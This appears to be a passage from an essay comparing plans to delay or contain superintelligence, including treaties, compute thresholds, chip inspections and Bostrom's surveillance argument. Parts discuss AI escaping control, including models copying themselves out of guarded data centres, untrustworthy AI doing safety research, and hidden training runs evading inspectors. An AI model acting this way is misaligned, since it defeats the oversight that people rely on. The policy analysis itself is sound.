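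People who would refuse a risk in Häggström's taxi to save five minutes might still accept one in Bostrom's surgery to save their lives. But the objection about consent applies even if the gamble is a good one, just as a surgeon needs permission for an operation with excellent odds. A launch would affect everyone, so people can't each decide only for themselves. If a young, healthy majority voted to wait, a patient with six months to live would be harmed by a decision they also hadn't consented to. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people generally have more to gain from an early launch. A vote would make the decision more legitimate, but it wouldn't prevent the deaths of those who lost.

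### Facts and values

Some of these disagreements are about facts, so evidence could in principle settle them. They include how many deaths AI would prevent, how likely it is to kill everyone, whether five more years of research would lower that risk, and whether a government could end a pause it had started. People may have to decide before they have good answers, but more evidence would bring honest opponents closer together.

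Weighing delay against catastrophe requires value judgments about how much to count future people, whether to give priority to the worst off, and whose consent a gamble needs. Two people could agree that a delay would cause 30 million deaths and lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, yet disagree about whether to delay. Someone who counts only the 8.2 billion people alive today would oppose it, because the lower risk would save an expected 8.2 million lives. If the other person also counts 82 billion future people, the expected number saved rises to about 90 million, and they would support the delay.

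Some of the numbers in the models mix the two. Economists can estimate γ and the value of a year of life from the risks people take for higher wages, but those risks are small and voluntary, and the rest of humanity survives if the worker dies. Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people feel these are different, and wage studies can't determine whether those people are right.

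Values alone also don't determine whether policy should favor delay or speed. Concern for future generations usually favors delay, but if Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that a slower world stays in danger for longer, the same concern favors speed. Someone who cares only about living people would want to wait if the risk were high and research were reducing it quickly. Both sides therefore need to know how much safer a given delay would make the technology, but this is an assumption in the models rather than a finding.

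## Choosing the controls

A delay makes people safer only if someone can enforce it. Suleyman and Bhaskar end their book with ten steps toward containment, and others have since published more specific plans for AI. These include a campaign group's policy plan, a draft treaty, a scenario in which the United States and China slow down together, and a strategy built on threats of sabotage. The plans forbid very different things, but most depend on governments knowing where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for.

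### Suleyman's ten steps

Suleyman arranges the steps as widening circles, from the few people who build a technology out to the whole public. He begins with technical safety, for which he wants an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, a legal minimum for companies' spending on safety research, tough tests before release and an off switch that works. The next step is audits, because a safety measure does little good if nobody can check it. These would include red teaming, in which friendly attackers probe AI systems for weaknesses. He then turns to choke points, where governments can slow development and give regulators time to catch up, because a handful of companies dominate advanced chips, the machines that make them and cloud computing.

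In the fourth step, Suleyman wants the people who build a technology to prove that it is safe, and he tells critics to become practitioners because he finds hands-on experience more credible. The fifth step is for businesses, where he would like new kinds of company that combine profit with a social purpose. His own experience isn't encouraging, since DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google, its owner, for a more independent legal structure and didn't get it. In the sixth step, governments build technology themselves, record the harm it does, license the most capable systems, and tax capital more heavily, including automation, to support people through the change.

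The seventh step is alliances, in the form of an equivalent to the nuclear treaties, with an international AI Audit Authority to monitor developments. The eighth is a culture in which developers share their failures so others can avoid them. The ninth is popular movements, because Suleyman doubts technologists and governments will do enough without public pressure. The tenth is coherence, which means making the other nine reinforce one another.

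In *AI's Wave*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call many of these proposals naive. Their main example is the Apollo programme for safety. They borrow a contrast from the economist Richard Nelson, who asked why a country that could put a man on the moon couldn't lift people out of poverty. Engineers knew what a moon landing would look like, whereas people disagree about what would count as making AI safe. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any country or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development worldwide. They are less critical of the steps on government and alliances, which they think European and American lawmakers have begun to put into practice.

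They also point out that Suleyman keeps writing about what "we" must do. He admits that no such "we" exists and proposes to build one through movements, his ninth step. His plan depends heavily on that step, because several of the others need a public that already wants them.

Scott Shapiro, a professor of law and philosophy at Yale, made more practical objections when he reviewed the book for The Guardian in September 2023. Suleyman suggests that AI companies spend 20% of their research budgets on safety, and Shapiro asks why they would divert money from getting products to market. A law could compel them, but officials would then have to decide what counts as safety research, and companies would have an incentive to relabel work they were already doing. Shapiro also thinks a ban on AI in political advertising would violate the First Amendment to the US constitution. He complains that Suleyman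 proposes a treaty against proliferation without explaining how anyone would enforce it.

Shapiro's cleverest argument is that if the book's predictions are right, people can ignore its proposals, since AI will soon be able to tell them how to contain AI. He has a point that Suleyman is oddly hopeful about AI solving climate change but gloomy about it solving containment. But the hardest part of containment is getting rival states and companies to act against their immediate interests, which good advice doesn't do. Shapiro also thought progress might stall, as it had in earlier "AI winters", and give societies time to adapt, but it hasn't stalled in the three years since.

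Shapiro's objection about enforcement is the one that the later plans try hardest to answer.

### ControlAI's twenty years

ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan addresses only the risk of human extinction from AI, and it has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries pass laws and create regulators that should stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, Stability, international institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or attempts by rogue groups. In the third, Flourishing, scientists work out how to measure intelligence and how to build powerful AI that people can control.

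The first phase would prohibit the deliberate creation of superintelligence and several things that could lead to it. Developers couldn't build AI that improves other AI, AI that can break out of the environment it runs in, or AI whose behaviour they can't predict well enough to set bounds on it. A national regulator would license large training runs, the data centres that host them, and new uses that might make an approved model much more capable. For the second phase, ControlAI proposes an international commission to set the limits, a tribunal to settle disputes, and a joint laboratory to do advanced research under international supervision.

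ControlAI's target is much narrower than Suleyman's. He worries about engineered pathogens, automated war, cheap fraud and job losses, and people could do some of that damage with today's AI. ControlAI's plan could work perfectly and still leave most of those problems unsolved. Suleyman, however, never asks for a general ban on superintelligence, and his own company is trying to build a version of it. Someone can therefore support one narrow path and reject the other.

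A narrow target makes violations easier to define, but a licensing system based on computing power would be hard to maintain for 20 years, because regulators would have to keep lowering their thresholds as training became more efficient. ControlAI's ban on using AI to improve AI would probably slow these efficiency gains, though human researchers also produce them.

### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published their draft treaty in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence until people know how to build it safely, which they think could take decades. The treaty sorts new training runs by size:

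| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approved methods only, with written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions |

The upper limit is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, released in 2024. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Existing models could stay in use, since their weights are often public and can't be recalled, but the treaty bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

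The most controversial part is a ban on some research. It covers methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and better AI chips. Scher and colleagues say they dislike the ban but can't see how to avoid it, because AI improves through both more computing and better algorithms, and if only one were limited, progress would continue through the other. They worry most about large jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress.

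Research on particular applications, including medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, could continue. The United States and China would run the system through a council on which each would have a veto. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips.

### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published another called *AI 2040* and named its recommendation Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of it, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

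Plan A permits much more than the MIRI treaty. Companies keep training and selling better models, but only in licensed data centres that both governments can audit, and up to a ceiling on capability. The two governments raise the ceiling together until the mid-2030s, when they stop at AI about as able as the greatest human experts. For most of the following decade, they use millions of copies of it to work out how to make superintelligence safe. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* notes that the economy still roughly doubles every year during this "slowdown", and that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s.

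The two plans differ mainly over whether people can safely use very capable AI to solve the problem of controlling AI. Alexander admits that the AI doing this research may not be trustworthy. Plan A therefore relies on guarded data centres with connections too slow for a model to copy itself out, and on AI from other companies and countries to monitor everything it does. Scher and colleagues call a similar idea an irresponsible gamble. They argue that an early system may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, while a stronger one may be too dangerous to use. If they are right, Plan A raises the limit on AI capability toward the danger it is meant to prevent. But the treaty gives up the best available tool for ending the pause if the AI Futures Project is right.

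The plans also differ on duration. Scher and colleagues want a halt of unlimited length. Alexander thinks any deal will decay, citing the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. Hidden computers also get more dangerous the longer they run, and better technology eventually makes dangerous training possible for a university. He therefore wants the two countries to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two.

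The AI Futures Project also describes a stricter alternative, Plan S. In the discussion of the scenario, one supporter of a delay of more than 25 years suggested another variant, which would restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He thinks this alone would in many cases provide a delay of 15 to 30 years. Plan A does roughly the reverse, building many data centres while suppressing algorithmic progress. That produces more wealth along the way, but if someone discovered a surprising new algorithm, many chips would already be available to run it.

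### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that even without a treaty, states will sabotage any rival that seems about to gain dominance through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state might start with spying and covert cyberattacks and end by bombing data centres. They think this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by agreeing on what would provoke an attack. They also want states to keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and to compete in less dangerous uses of AI.

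Threatening to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance requires much less trust than a treaty, and it permits nearly everything else. But it needs very good intelligence. In nuclear deterrence, a state can wait until missiles are in the air before it retaliates. With sabotage, it has to act before its rival succeeds, and nobody knows what the last few months before superintelligence would look like from outside. Suppose a government thinks domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict that sabotage would start. It should attack once it believes the rival has a 10% chance of being about to succeed. If governments judge these chances correctly and attack at exactly that point, nine out of ten attacks will hit projects that weren't about to succeed.

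Sabotage also becomes less effective as states learn to expect it. They can bury data centres, spread them out or keep them secret, and a model copied elsewhere survives the destruction of the data centre where it was trained.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Forbids | Permits | Enforced by | Meant to last | Likely ways to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's ten steps | Little outright, though licences would restrict the most capable systems | Most development | Companies, national regulators, a future treaty | Indefinitely | States and companies don't join in |
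| ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* | Superintelligence and the steps toward it | Licensed AI below set limits | National regulators, then international bodies | 20 years | Cheaper training, countries that don't join |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, research toward superintelligence | Existing models, specialised AI | The United States and China, in the end by force | Until it is safe, perhaps decades | Hidden chips, a new method, a veto |
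| AI Futures Project's Plan A | AI above a rising ceiling | Commercial AI in audited data centres | The United States and China | Until about 2040 | The deal collapses, or the AI escapes control |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A bid for dominance | Everything else, apart from sales to dangerous groups | Each state, by threatening sabotage | As long as rivals can carry out the threat | Bad intelligence, escalation, hidden projects |

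### Why chips are a choke point

A modern AI model is built from data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in minutes, but computing power requires physical chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, wired together and running for weeks.

Very few companies can make those chips. Nvidia designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and perhaps two or three of its plants make most of the ones used in AI. TSMC prints the finest patterns on the silicon with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The chips also need a special kind of fast memory that comes mainly from two or three suppliers. A government that wanted to make its own chips in secret would have to reproduce all of this, which rich countries have struggled to do even openly.

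AI chips are also fairly easy to tell apart from phone chips, because they have far more of this memory and many circuits for multiplying matrices. So a regulator can track them without tracking every phone. AI chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a country that loses its supply falls behind.

American export controls on AI chips already use this choke point, and they seem to have an effect. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House committee on competition with China, reported that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power because of the controls and because they have less money. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But the Chinese laboratories still score well on many industry tests, so the chip shortage has slowed them less than the spending gap might suggest.

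Taiwan is an awkward choke point because China claims the island, and a war over it could destroy the plants. Scher and colleagues hope for an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts although it isn't a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### What inspectors could check

Inspectors would first have to find the chips that already exist. Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to register every group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a model near the top of the market in 2023. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to register anything. Owners could keep their chips but would have to house them in monitored buildings. Officials would compare the register with manufacturers' sales records and with electricity use, and would track new chips from the factory onward.

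Then inspectors would have to find out what the chips are doing. Running a finished model takes much less communication between chips than training one, at least with 2025 methods. If engineers connect the chips with slow cables, people can still use the model but can't easily train a large new one. Inspectors can also measure power, heat and network traffic from outside the machines.

A more precise method is to make the operator log every job and have inspectors rerun a sample. Suppose a data centre logs 100,000 jobs, and inspectors repeat a random 1% of them on computers they trust. If the operator faked 500 entries to hide a forbidden training run, the chance that the sample misses all 500 is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. In practice, large computations don't come out exactly the same twice, so inspectors would need a way to tell harmless variation from cheating. The method also can't detect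 jobs run on chips that aren't in the log.

Chips might eventually carry tamper-resistant hardware that reports their activity. Scher and colleagues think a version that could withstand a capable state is two to five years away. Alexander expects Plan A's monitoring equipment sooner, within one or two years. Until such hardware exists, both sides would need inspectors in each other's data centres or would have to switch the chips off. On-site inspectors have a precedent in nuclear power, where the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two at each commercial plant.

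Research is harder to inspect than hardware because people can do it with a whiteboard. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential. Governments could interview them and keep track of where they work. Anyone who reported a secret project would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum abroad. Their reports would be useful because insiders may know about work that inspectors can't see, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed.

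### What would erode the control

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100s and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. By their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden chips would pass the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The same chips would need 16 years for a run 500 times as large, roughly the size of the largest runs of 2025. The treaty could therefore still prevent a disaster even if a violation went undetected, as long as a dangerous training run takes far more compute than the limit allows.

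Better algorithms would close that gap. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, inspectors would have to cut the 16-chip allowance to less than one chip within three years to keep the same protection. The treaty therefore depends heavily on its research ban.

The treaty also has a gap for small groups of chips. Nobody would monitor sixteen H100s, which would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which new training runs are banned. But they would exceed the lower limit on further training of existing models in about ten weeks. Scher and colleagues expect to revise their numbers, and they probably need to do so here.

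Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI improvement. If a country had chips equivalent to two million H100s, the missing 1.5% would equal 30,000 H100s, enough to complete one of the largest training runs of 2025 in a little over six months. The reassurance therefore comes mostly from the decade estimate, which assumes that the secret project can't get much better algorithms.

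Even people who like the plan disagree about how to keep those algorithms from improving. The AI Futures Project wants AI research to be public, so that no company can hide a dangerous discovery. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says in its subtitle that people could then learn what's scary and stop doing it. In the comments on the scenario, one critic objected that somebody would then publish a method efficient enough to run superintelligence on ordinary hardware. He would make it a serious crime to share advanced AI research with people who lack a security clearance. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, answered that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter added that if only the two governments knew an efficient method, each could secretly run it, and the deal would rest on trust again. Openness protects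 better than secrecy against the two governments, but worse against small groups. Since Plan A is a deal between governments, openness fits it better, but only if nobody finds the efficient method.

Finally, monitoring gets harder if the models already in use become dangerous. Scher and colleagues designed their system around training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to help much in building superintelligence. They warned that once models can help, inspectors will also have to watch what people use them for, which is more intrusive and may not work. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, so a treaty signed now would need more of this monitoring than the draft provides.

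### Enforcement and China

Under the draft treaty, a country that suspects another of cheating can ask for a surprise inspection, and the suspect must open the site within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council acts by consensus, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as a model, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

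If inspections and sanctions fail, the treaty permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Other members promise not to treat these as acts of aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer attack on Iran's enrichment plant and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025, but these are precedents for attacking a weaker country without nuclear weapons. North Korea, which has nuclear weapons, has mostly faced sanctions. Neither the United States nor China could easily bomb the other's data centres, so between these two countries, which matter most, the treaty depends on much the same threats as *Superintelligence Strategy*. It would still help by defining a violation and giving each side better evidence than spies alone would.

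China may be more willing to sign than Americans assume. Alexander argues that China is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. But Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that whatever makes Plan A attractive to Beijing, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, is likely to make it unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that kept a decisive American lead would look to China like an attempt to hold it down, even if both countries feared the same danger.

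I think this is the most serious objection to both the treaty and Plan A, and better inspections won't resolve it. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the costs of their treaty. They think leaders would accept that loss if they understood the risk of extinction. They may be right, but the treaty then depends on persuading those leaders first. In the meantime, governments can prepare. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to work on shared guidelines and verification methods, which would keep an agreement possible without committing anyone to it.

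### Permitted uses caught by the rules

All of these limits use computing power as a stand-in for danger, but harmless projects can also use a lot of it. ESM3, a protein-design model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. It can't plan or hold a conversation, but it would exceed the treaty's main limit. AlphaFold 2 took several hundred times less computing power and would have needed no permission.

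The treaty lets officials exempt projects such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either the American or the Chinese government can veto an exemption. A drug company would also have to show its training code and data to an international body, and it may fear that its secrets will leak. Every supercomputer counts as a registered group of chips, including those universities use for physics or weather forecasting. Scher and colleagues concede that they may need to narrow their definition of AI to exclude things like spellcheckers.

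Looser exemptions would protect more of these uses, but they would also help cheaters. From the outside, a large training run for a medical model may look just like one for a general model, so inspectors would have to read the code and examine the data. The treaty also gives military and intelligence data centres lighter inspections to protect their secrets, though a rival would most expect to find a hidden project there.

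The exemptions also do little for general models like the one behind Microsoft's diagnostic system. Hospitals could keep using existing models but couldn't have a much better one, even if only doctors would use it.

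## Checking that control does not become oppression

The inspectors in the draft treaty would visit data centres, read companies' code and interview their researchers. This would give them a lot of power over a few thousand people. If anyone could make the dangerous technology at home, the same protection would require power over everyone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) describes what that might involve.

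### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks luck has kept humanity from drawing one, and nobody can put a ball back.

In his main example, a nuclear bomb needs no enriched uranium or plutonium, and anyone can set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Governments could close physics departments and confiscate glass and batteries, but other people would work out the secret and some would hide their materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city whatever the punishment, the world would have about 8,200 such people today.

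Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

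The semi-anarchic default condition has three features. States can't watch people closely enough to stop every small group from breaking the law. No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their security is at stake. Human motives vary so much that a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them.

He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability:

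| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and well-meaning people use it | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution |
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Preventive policing |
| 2a | A few powerful actors gain from using a devastating technology | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Global governance |
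| 2b | Many people each gain from doing a little damage | Global warming of 15–20°C instead of about 3°C | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |

A Type 1 technology doesn't have to be both very easy to use and very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could instead make a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

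The Type 0 example is far-fetched, but scientists have made serious mistakes about dangerous experiments. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute. Manhattan Project scientists had earlier calculated correctly that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

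### Why Bostrom turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom considers less drastic remedies first. He thinks giving up all new technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Getting defences before weapons can help, but it fails if the defence is always harder to build than the weapon.

Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. Suppose it takes between 1 and 100,000 attackers to devastate civilisation, and each tenfold range is equally likely. Halving the number of would-be attackers prevents the disaster only if the number needed lies between the new total and the old one. That gap spans about 0.3 (the base-10 logarithm of 2) of the five tenfold ranges, so the risk falls by about 6 percentage points. Bostrom reasons similarly and suggests a reduction of 5% or 10%.

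That leaves policing and global governance. To stop a Type 1 disaster, a state would have to notice anyone preparing an attack and intervene in time. But a state that can watch all its citizens may still start a nuclear war. Better domestic control may even make wars worse, as conscription and war propaganda did. Type 2a therefore calls for an authority that can restrain states. The same authority could force reluctant governments to watch their citizens, which may be necessary because a single country that refused might let someone release a pathogen that kills billions. Bostrom notes that a sufficiently dominant superpower could in theory play this role.

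Bostrom illustrates the policing with a thought experiment called the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" (the name is deliberately Orwellian) around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to a human "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse.

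He calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP if the system cost $140 per person per year. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion a year, which is less than 1% of world GDP when adjusted for lower prices in poor countries, but about 1.2% at market exchange rates. Nobody has built such a system, so the $140 is an assumption about what it might cost. But rich countries could afford it even if it cost several times more, so the expense is unlikely to protect their citizens from it for long.

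Bostrom also argues that governments may be too late if they wait for the danger to appear. Building a reliable Panopticon would take years, while a blogger might explain how to misuse a new laboratory result within days of its publication. Governments could therefore build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it makes oppression more likely even if nobody intends to activate the system. As a safeguard, he suggests a design in which several independent parties have to agree before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision.

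Bostrom never offers surveillance as a cure for everything and discusses its dangers himself, as a commenter pointed out on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay that attacks his paper. Critics sometimes write as if he wanted governments to start building surveillance systems, but he concludes only that the hypothesis is one reason to favour stronger policing and global governance, and says he hasn't weighed it against the reasons on the other side. For the near future, he suggests limited steps such as requiring background checks in some biology laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that people don't need their own synthesizers. He adds that such steps cover only some dangers and that fundamental changes may be the only general solution.

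### What he leaves unweighed

Bostrom says the case for these powers is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he doesn't estimate that probability or how likely the powers are to produce a lasting tyranny. We need both estimates to judge whether the system is worth building.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a Type 1 technology will devastate civilisation this century, and the Panopticon would cut that to 5%. If a lasting tyranny would be just as bad as devastation, the Panopticon is worth having only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 5 percentage points.

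But tyranny may be worse than devastation, because civilisation could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that a global surveillance dystopia might count as an existential catastrophe if nobody could ever overthrow it. If tyranny is ten times as bad as devastation, the acceptable increase in its risk drops from 5 points to half a point. By his own values, Bostrom therefore has a strong reason to fear his remedy, unless the disaster it prevents would also be permanent.

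He replies that a careful surveillance project begun in calm times might lower the risk of tyranny by avoiding the need for a worse project begun in a panic. That could happen, but a panicked government might instead take over the careful project and remove its safeguards, which would be much quicker than starting from nothing.

### Abuse, error and lasting tyranny

Past police states needed many people to carry out surveillance. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informants to watch 16 million people, and the government still fell in 1989. Bostrom told UnHerd that governments can already collect enormous amounts of data but that their analysts can read only a little of it. AI could read everyone's messages, estimate what each person thinks of the leader and write propaganda tailored to them. A regime that used AI in these ways might become "immune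 to overthrow".

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) argue that whoever defines humanity and decides what threatens it gains a great deal of power, and that a "global security elite" acting on humanity's behalf would probably use that power to extend existing hierarchies between countries. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp use "response risk" for the danger that a recommended response does more harm than good. They want more democratic judgement about which risks to accept.

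In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry misunderstand Bostrom, and that Bostrom's measures get harsher only as the threat gets worse. That is a fair reading of most of Bostrom's paper, but Bostrom also argues that governments may need the system before anyone can see the threat. Nobody could then check whether the system was proportionate.

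Ćirković worries that oppression may create the people it is supposed to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. During China's Cultural Revolution, she watches Red Guards beat her father to death, and she later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković fears a vicious circle in which surveillance radicalises people and governments respond with more surveillance.

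A novel is weak evidence about who becomes a terrorist. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, formed in a democracy. And if halving the number of would-be attackers lowers the risk by only about 6 percentage points, doubling the number raises the risk by about the same amount. Anyone who uses Bostrom's calculation to dismiss deradicalisation should also worry less about Ćirković's circle. The calculation is less reassuring about surveillance itself, because an attacker who got a job inside the system could disable it or turn it against everyone else.

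The system would also make mistakes. Bostrom says that after terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real plotter. Even without arrests, people who know that someone may be watching tend to avoid unpopular ideas. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need some privacy to form new ideas. A society that lost that privacy might become worse at noticing its mistakes, including mistakes in how it runs the surveillance.

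It's unclear how much safety people would get in return. In 2014, a US government oversight board reviewed the bulk collection of phone records and found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. The Panopticon might do better, since cameras worn around everyone's neck would reveal far more than phone records. But the finding is a good reason to ask for evidence before accepting that more data means more safety.

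### Looking into the urn

Ćirković thinks Bostrom gave up too soon on controlling invention. Bostrom treats each new technology almost as a random draw, although he grants that people sometimes get clues in advance. Ćirković wants researchers to map which technologies depend on which others and identify the lines of research that lead to black balls. He compares them to a good mechanic, who knows which parts of an engine are likely to fail even if the car's owner finds it bewildering. Governments could then restrict those few lines of research without watching the whole population.

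The warning about mirror bacteria shows that scientists can sometimes identify a dangerous technology a decade or more in advance. But a good survey of such technologies would also be a list of the most promising weapons, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information. A survey would help least with technologies that nobody foresees, which are the ones Bostrom worries about most. Still, each danger that researchers foresee removes one reason to monitor everybody.

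Bostrom may also underrate better defences as an alternative to surveillance. He says that if a single attacker could cause a pandemic that killed billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to leave its citizens unwatched. But good enough vaccines, masks and air filters would make such a pathogen much less dangerous. He recommends work on some of these, and his argument for surveillance applies only where they fall short.

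### Power in a few trusted hands

A government can gain enormous power by deciding who may have the most advanced AI, even if it otherwise leaves its citizens alone. This is the danger in what Harris calls "Lock It Down". Rulers have always needed soldiers, police and taxpayers, who could refuse to cooperate. Bostrom mentions in a note that an AI police force and robot workers could end that dependence. If so, a licence to build such systems would be worth far more than an ordinary monopoly.

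Publishing the models would spread the danger along with the power. Aguirre argues in *Keep the Future Human* that it might not even spread the power very well. Anyone can use a free operating system, yet Microsoft, Apple and Google still dominate the market. A person who downloads a powerful model needs computers to run it, and the largest companies have by far the most.

An unrestricted race could also concentrate power. If AI speeds up AI research, a developer with a small lead may turn it into a large one, and no regulator would be there to stop it. Limiting the technology to a few licensed holders is better than leaving it to a few winners whom the public can't supervise, but only if the public can actually supervise the licence holders.

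The number of holders matters as well. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of leaking a dangerous model and a 10% chance of ever falling under a would-be dictator's control:

| Number of holders | Chance of at least one leak in a year | Chance that a dictator controls all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 1% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 18% | Negligible |

On these invented numbers, going from one holder to a handful removes most of the danger of monopoly and adds fairly little danger of a leak. But the calculation assumes the holders are independent. A government could seize five companies in its own country almost as easily as one, so it helps more to have holders in different countries.

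Aguirre suggests public or nonprofit AI developers, a national fund that owns shares in AI companies and pays dividends to citizens, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. A dividend would share the money without giving citizens a say in what the systems do. Democratic oversight of public developers might do more to share control, if legislators understood the systems well enough to oversee them.

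### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that people can live under a strong state and remain free if society is also strong. By society's power, they mean ordinary people's ability to organise, protest, vote and sue. If the state is much stronger than society, it becomes despotic. If it is much weaker, people may suffer from violence or from rigid customs that nobody can challenge. Liberty survives in a corridor between these extremes, where state and society are each strong enough to check the other.

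The corridor slopes upward, so the state and society can grow stronger together. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. In 1944, the economist Friedrich Hayek warned that a larger state would lead to serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson reply that many European states grew much larger after the war and remained free, because elections, unions and courts grew stronger too.

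Suleyman and Bhaskar describe the narrow path as a balance between openness and closure, which suggests that each extra control reduces freedom. The corridor suggests judging a control by how well people can check its use. A new power for inspectors may be acceptable if the public also gains a new power to inspect them, but dangerous otherwise. By this standard, a weak power that nobody can challenge may be worse than a strong one that a court can stop.

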